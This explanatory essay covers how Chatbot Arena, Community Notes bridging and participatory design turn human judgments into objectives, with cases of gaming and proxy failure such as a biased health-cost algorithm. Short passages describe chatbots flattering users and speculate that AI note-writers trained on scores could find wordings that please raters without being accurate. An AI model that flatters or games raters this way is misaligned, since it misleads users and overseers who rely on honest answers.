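Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. Developers want a high place on the leaderboard and can learn what voters like, so they may be able to game the test even though visitors can ask anything.

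One thing voters like is length. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that predicts each vote. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cz)),

where a and b are the two models' scores, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and c measures how much length affects votes. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) give a z of only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The full version also covers headers, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

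The adjusted scores measure substance imperfectly. Longer answers may also be better, for example when they explain their reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate length from quality. A developer can also exploit a style feature that the formula leaves out.

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 showed how much a model tuned for leaderboard voters could differ from the one developers received. Meta's announcement advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The leaderboard's operators then disclosed that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked 32nd when they tested it, according to The Decoder, which cautions that the differences between scores were often marginal. heise online's *Meta cheats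 on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta denied training on benchmarks.

Later that month, Arena extended its style adjustment to cover emojis and emotional tone, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time. This is consistent with tuning for cheerfulness, though cheerful answers may also have differed in quality.

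### Luck, practice and better models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain by finding a variant that voters really prefer, or just by finding the one that happened to draw the most favorable voters.

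To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. Margins that wide make a 17-point gap unremarkable, but they also support the concern about selection. If a company tested 27 identical copies with the same margins, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new votes arrived. It also objected that the gain of about 100 points in the researchers' simulation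 depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage gained by pleasing voters in ways unrelated to quality, because the new voters have the same tastes. Arena considers it legitimate to use the leaderboard to find the variant people like best, and it is, as long as people like that variant for good reasons.

Developers can also train on the prompts that visitors submit to Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, using Arena data for 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, they beat a Llama model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the gain did not carry over to general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge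 instead of human voters. The experiment also cannot distinguish gaming from useful practice, since a model that trains on people's questions should get better at answering them.

The prompts were less varied than one might expect from the number of visitors. In the traffic that Singh and colleagues analyzed, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Software developers were overrepresented among the visitors, so even a huge number of votes could underrepresent other uses.

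Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows private variants. However, it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A company that gets a score shortly before release must confirm that the public model will be identical to the one tested. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter for voters with anomalous patterns, added in September 2025. In May 2026, Arena corrected for a tendency to favor the model on the left in some comparisons.

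In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that also counts factual accuracy. AI agents with web search checked more than 2 million claims from models' answers. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's accuracy and its popularity, and most of the top models lost points as accuracy was given more weight. Voters often cannot check an answer, much like the evaluators who accepted wrong answers in experiments. A model can game the accuracy check by making no claims, so the new ranking gives accuracy a default weight of 25 percent and leaves the rest to voters.

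*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways people can still deliberately manipulate a leaderboard: voting strategically, choosing prompts that favor one model, and entering irrelevant models to change the ranking of the others. The last method works like adding the clumsy report in the Borda-count example.

### Notes that need agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), combines judgments differently. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if it appeals to raters who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper named after the pilot version, give the formula:

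predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- The predicted rating is near 1 if rater u should find note n helpful, and near 0 if not.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's own leniency.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. This is the note's score.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

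The program estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without labels for who is on which side. It chooses values that make its predictions as accurate as possible while keeping the numbers small. The penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the program explains a rating by shared viewpoint whenever it can. X publishes notes that score at least 0.40, a threshold also given in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

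Suppose 14 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 6 have a viewpoint of +1. For simplicity, μ is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and there are no penalties.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 14 raters at −1 | 14 | 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the six raters at +1 | 0 | 4 |
| Overall share of helpful ratings | 70% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | −0.50 | −0.02 |
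| Note's score (iₙ) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at −1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at +1, which matches their votes. If 100 more raters at −1 called the note helpful, its share of helpful ratings would rise to 95 percent, but its score would stay at 0.30. In a leaderboard that pools votes, those 100 raters would decide the result.

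The condition is weaker than requiring a majority in each camp. In this example, the score depends on the average of the two camps' approval rates, so a note that all of one camp and 30 percent of the other approved would score 0.45. X applies further checks that the example leaves out.

### Accuracy, speed, coverage and manipulation

The founding study comes close to testing bridging directly. Under its earlier rule, Twitter published a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by that rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 percent less likely to agree. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the baseline methods, and Republicans found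 them about ten points more helpful.

Because the 84 percent rule was also strict, strictness alone probably does not explain the difference. However, the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. In the next survey, which did not include the old rule, the figure for bridging notes was 26 percent. The algorithm also dropped roughly half of the raters for poor records, so it changed more than how votes were counted. The surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds about misleading posts, not how often notes are correct.

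Agreement among raters is a proxy for accuracy, and raters have reasons to seek agreement itself. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that when a note scores below a lower threshold (−0.05 in its account, −0.08 in the founding paper), X may count this against the author and everyone who called the note helpful. A rater who believes an unpopular note is right may therefore do better by voting with the expected consensus. If many raters do this, their agreement is weaker evidence of what they think.

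The need for agreement also makes the system slow. By November 2026, it covered about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X recalculated the scores every hour. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) finds that the penalty on a note's score has the same effect as starting every note with about nine neutral ratings. A note whose score would eventually settle at 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach the passing score of 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs 36. Until a note has enough ratings, X withholds it while people continue to read the post it addresses. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies another cause of delay, which is that the formula, after accounting for viewpoint, gives a careful rater no more influence on a note's score than a careless one.

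Many notes get too few ratings to be scored. Half of the 15,368 notes written in the pilot had four ratings or fewer, below the minimum of five. After the team removed notes and raters that did not meet its requirements, only 5,787 notes, or 38 percent, received a final score. The present system has many more raters, but also many more notes.

Bridging makes crude manipulation harder, since extra votes from one side add little, but a note's supporters can still raise its score by posing as raters from the other side. If six supporters of the partisan note first build a rating history that places them at +1 and then rate the note helpful, half of the raters on that side now approve, and the note's score rises from 0.30 to 0.55. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, lists some of X's defenses, including detecting groups of accounts that rate together and holding back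 provisionally helpful notes to gather more ratings.

The formula also captures only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still represents each viewpoint by a single number and expects to add more as its data grow. In the pilot, a second number barely improved predictions. But if the first number mainly separates left from right in one country, the two sides could agree on a note about a foreign dispute and both make the same mistake.

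### How much the counting rule explains

Bridging can remove an error only if people with different viewpoints disagree about it. Flattery and cheerful formatting appeal to people of all politics, so a flattering answer could score very well under the Community Notes formula. Like bridging, Arena's style adjustment adds a term that absorbs an unwanted influence on votes. Arena's staff had to specify length and emojis themselves, while the Community Notes program finds the main line of disagreement in the data. Neither method corrects for a preference that its formula leaves out.

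Who rates the output may matter as much as how the system counts the ratings. ChatGPT users rated answers written for them, and most Arena votes come from the person who wrote the prompt. Community Notes raters judge public notes written by other people. Someone whose bad business plan GPT-4o had praised might have liked the answer, while a stranger, whatever their politics, could have recognized the flattery.

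The three systems also face different amounts of optimization. OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on user ratings, and companies can test dozens of variants on Arena before a release. Most people who write notes cannot test thousands of wordings to find the highest-scoring one. If AI systems wrote notes and trained on the scores, they might find wordings that please both camps without being accurate. Notes also have an easier task in one respect, because they usually make a specific factual claim that raters can check, and X can publish nothing when raters disagree, while a chatbot has to give some answer.

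The strongest evidence for bridging is therefore Twitter's comparison, which kept the same contributors but changed the rule for choosing notes. It supports the view that a varied crowd is more useful when the rule requires agreement across its divisions. It does not show that a more varied crowd produces better notes, because nobody compared one crowd with another. Bridging does depend on variety, however, because if every rater of the partisan note had been at −1, the program could not have distinguished partisan support from general approval.

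Applying the same rule to chatbots would require collecting feedback differently, because the formula compares how different people rate the same item, and a private ChatGPT conversation normally has one rater. A developer would have to get users' permission and show the same answers to people with different viewpoints who had no stake in the conversation.

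## Field cases of affected people helping to set objectives

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Because these programs are expensive, the health systems use algorithms to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used one that scored patients by the likely cost of their care in the coming year, as a proxy for how much help they needed. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

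The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital, which automatically selected everyone above the 97th percentile of the score. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulated swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

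The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs as specified. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a review of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. The fault was in using cost as the label, the outcome the algorithm learned to predict, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

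Doctors did little to correct the problem, although they could enroll patients with scores as low as the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score level. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The researchers trained three algorithms that differed only in what they predicted, to see how much the label mattered. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

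| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A designer could have defended any of these labels, yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first label to the last. The instruction "Find the patients who need help" was underspecified, and the choice of label determined which patients counted as needing help.

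The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test measured. Diagnoses also undercount illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the true gap may have been larger.

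### What would have caught the fault

A more varied design team might have included someone who knew that spending depends on access to care, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same needs. Companies, nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had still all overlooked this and built similar cost-based tools, and an actuarial society had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Patients could not easily have exposed the problem either, because none of them could compare their scores with other people's.

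Better measurement theory would have helped. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes an earlier study of which medical records best predict a stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause. The model had mostly identified people who use a lot of health care, because a stroke enters the records only if someone seeks treatment and gets a diagnosis. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer wrote that study in 2017 and also worked on the 2019 study. They had already seen that medical records can reflect use of care rather than illness, which probably helped them recognize the problem again.

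The case best supports audits in which the auditors have a measure of the real goal. This team had the algorithm's scores, its objective, and separate data on patients' health. An auditor who had only the costs, or who never compared racial groups, would have approved the algorithm. People with different experience could plausibly help an auditor decide which groups and outcomes to compare, but this case does not test that.

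### A food-donation allocator

In Pittsburgh, the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organizations such as food pantries. Staff dispatchers chose the recipients, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They tended to choose organizations that came to mind easily, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. The staff wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly, but did not know how to weigh need against driving distance.

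Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an algorithm for allocating food donations with donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff. It used factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as distance, local poverty, access to food and the date of the last donation. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and a program estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten said the estimated model reflected their views better, and five chose their own rule.

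Writing a rule and choosing between pairs of options could lead the same person to different objectives. One staff member's written rule favored poor areas, but her choices favored short drives, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices. Another participant preferred his written rule because he thought a policy should follow from principles, even though the rule matched only 76 percent of his later choices and the model estimated from his choices matched 90 percent. A designer who used only one method would have decided part of the objective without noticing.

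For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants suggested the weights, which averaged 46 percent for staff, 24 percent for recipient organizations, 19 percent for volunteers and 11 percent for donors. Three staff members and eight people from recipient organizations took part, so each staff member's model counted about five times as much as that of each person from a recipient organization. A human dispatcher then chooses from the top 12 options.

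Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018, assuming that the dispatcher always took its first choice.

| Outcome | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got the least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
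| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulated deliveries, the algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. The test excluded recipients that were closed or did not handle the type of food, but dispatchers may have had other good reasons for their choices.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the participants contributed. Any program that keeps track of past donations could spread them more evenly than a busy dispatcher working from memory. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which is even more equal. The test didn't include an algorithm designed by the staff alone, although the researchers already had the three staff models and could have run them on the same records. The trial of a constitution written by the public, by contrast, included a model trained on the developer's own version. The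 outsiders' votes probably did shift food toward poorer areas, because their models weighted most factors about equally, while the staff models gave the most weight to travel time and the last donation.

The better evidence is that building the models exposed hidden disagreements and showed that the staff's informal rule had been underspecified. Staff members discovered that some of them had been favoring medium-sized organizations while others favored large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained.

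The clients who eat the food did not take part. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought the clients knew too little about the delivery process, so staff at recipient organizations represented them. All but one of the participants were white. A client might have raised a factor that was not on the list, such as whether a household without a kitchen could use the food.

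### Choosing among objectives and models

In the food project, participants decided how much each factor should count, but the researchers chose how to combine their views. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), analyze what happens when people also state preferences about the overall objective. Their main example is a planner who divides goods among people who care about inequality as well as their own share. The value of a division to person i is

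vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢDᵢ − βᵢAᵢ

Here uᵢ is the benefit person i gets from their own share. Dᵢ is how far they fall behind those who have more, and Aᵢ is how far they are ahead of those who have less, both averaged over everyone else. αᵢ and βᵢ measure how much they dislike being behind and being ahead, respectively. A standard planner maximizes the sum of the u values, while a participatory planner maximizes the sum of the v values.

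Suppose a truckload of food is worth 10 to one pantry and 9 to another, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.2 for both. The standard planner gives everything to the first pantry, for a total benefit of 10. By the pantries' own measure, which subtracts for inequality, the total is 5. The participatory planner divides the food so that each pantry gets a benefit of about 4.74. Both totals are then about 9.47, which is 0.53 lower than before by the standard measure and 4.47 higher by the pantries' own.

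Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss by the standard measure grows in proportion to how much people dislike inequality and does not depend on the number of people. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. However, one person may lose a great deal, and that person's loss can grow with the size of the group. In the example, the first pantry's benefit falls by more than half.

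These results show that people's views on the objective can be taken into account with little sacrifice, but not that doing so produces better objectives, because the gain is calculated with the participants' own stated measure, which the participatory planner maximizes by definition. Participants also choose among objectives that somebody has already listed, while in the theory of omitted attributes the danger comes from what is missing from the list.

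Model builders make many other choices that affect results, and Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about some of them in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*. Their test case was a model that predicts whether a person in the United States has public health coverage. Four design decisions, such as whether to use race or sex and whether to leave certain groups out of the data, led to 16,352 possible models. Four decisions about evaluation raised the number of combinations to 784,896.

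Volunteers from around the world answered questions about these decisions on a citizen-science website, and the researchers ruled out options that a wide majority found unacceptable. If people rejected half the options at each of the four design decisions, only 1,022 models would remain. Simson and colleagues report that the volunteers' choices could be better than common professional practice. An earlier review of 280 experiments in fair machine learning found that researchers took shortcuts such as dropping ethnic minorities from the data.

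This directly reduces underspecification, since it rules out models that the data alone would allow. It works best for choices that people can understand without training. The same paper cites evidence that non-experts who build models often look only at the percentage of correct answers and overlook overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but poorly on new cases. It also cites a study in which adjusting a model to laypeople's sense of fairness could make it fairer, although some individuals' input made it less fair.

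### Why ask the people affected

Thomas and Uminsky recommend three safeguards against overreliance on metrics: using several metrics without merging them into one score, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, especially those most affected. As an example of the first, they describe the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and used seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, but a firm that added the seven into one total would again have a single target.

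Their best evidence for asking people comes from emergency departments in English hospitals, which had waiting-time targets in the 2000s. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. The patients could show that something was wrong without understanding how hospitals were gaming the target. In this case people were doing the gaming, but an AI system's users could provide the same kind of check if they directly experience the outcome that the proxy is supposed to measure. The health-cost case was different because patients could not see how the algorithm had ranked others.

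In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) argue instead that designers cannot discover the right objective when people disagree about what a system is for. They discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photos and got false matches, 40 percent of them for people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

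Both sides had a point. Amazon judged the service by its intended use, and the ACLU by what could happen to the public if the police used it differently. More accurate measurements would not have settled which standard should apply. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions hard choices, in which neither option is better overall and people must commit to one. They therefore want formal channels for dissent during design, training and deployment, so that developers do not unknowingly make these choices alone. This argument strongly supports consulting people about what a system should do, but it gives much less reason to expect them to find technical loopholes.

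### Participation without power

Consulting people may change nothing if they have no influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing" and against projects that take people's time and knowledge without giving them much in return. Simson and colleagues see a similar danger in organizations that acknowledge people's input but barely use it.

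Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analyzed 56 publications and interviewed 12 of the people behind them for *Stakeholder Participation in AI*. They found that managers, funders or legislators had usually decided in advance what was open to discussion. Some public agencies, for instance, were legally required to use risk-assessment tools, so participants could discuss how to use them but not whether to. Project leaders also decided who counted as a stakeholder and what part each would play. In one project on educational software, the team had teachers imagine themselves as children instead of asking children. In another project, a model of each participant's preferences would keep voting indefinitely, even if the person's views changed.

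The food project is open to some of these criticisms, since the researchers chose the participants and the factors. But the participants set the weights, and 13 of them retrained their models after thinking further. Lee and colleagues also planned to let people join or update their models at any time. They argue that the right amount of participation depends on the problem, and that an organization with an uncontroversial goal, such as minimizing driving time, may not need much. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed called full participation absurd, because anyone who helped with every decision would have no time for anything else.

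Others answer the criticism by giving people more control. *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* (Young) argues that affected communities should decide which problems the technology addresses. In *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, Suresh (2023) developed tools with activists who monitor gender-related violence and who helped collect and label data and evaluate the models. Suresh also built Kaleidoscope, a program that helps people with no control over a model's development turn their sense of good behavior into explicit tests. Such tests could expose a flawed proxy, but someone with authority over the model must still act on the results.

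How much power participants need depends on what they contribute. Someone who points out a factual error may need only a developer who will check it. The researchers who studied the health algorithm had no authority over its manufacturer, but it cooperated after seeing their evidence. People who object to a system's purpose need more power, because a developer can understand their objection and still reject it. Simson and colleagues report that, in an earlier review of 80 participatory AI projects, only 10 percent involved stakeholders in design tasks such as choosing models or features. Most of these projects therefore provide little evidence about what affected people could do with control over an objective.

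### Which cases get reported

Published cases of participation are a selective sample. A project that collapses because nobody attends the meetings, or because managers ignore the suggestions, is less likely to produce a paper. Delgado and colleagues found their interviewees through publications, so their study would also tend to miss such failures. With closed design, it is the failures that attract attention. Lee and colleagues cite software for setting school start times in Boston, which was meant to reduce racial disparities but was never used after the community objected. Few people write about a successful algorithm that a small team designed without consulting anyone. Comparing published successes of participation with well-known failures of closed design would therefore exaggerate the benefit of consulting people.

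The participants in the food project were also self-selected volunteers, and only 15 of the original 23 completed every session. Many said they trusted the algorithm and the nonprofit more afterward, but people who volunteer for a year-long project may be easier to win over than those who never reply to the invitation. Higher trust is also not evidence that the objective is harder to game. Lee and colleagues think participants would find it hard to manipulate the allocator, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions, but they had not tested this in real use.

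Field cases can still show that a fault exists, how it arose and whether people without technical training can help specify an objective. To measure the benefit of including them, an organization would need to run two versions of its system. 412 Food Rescue could have alternated monthly between an allocator shaped only by staff and the shared one, and recorded refused donations, driving distances and how much food reached people who could use it.
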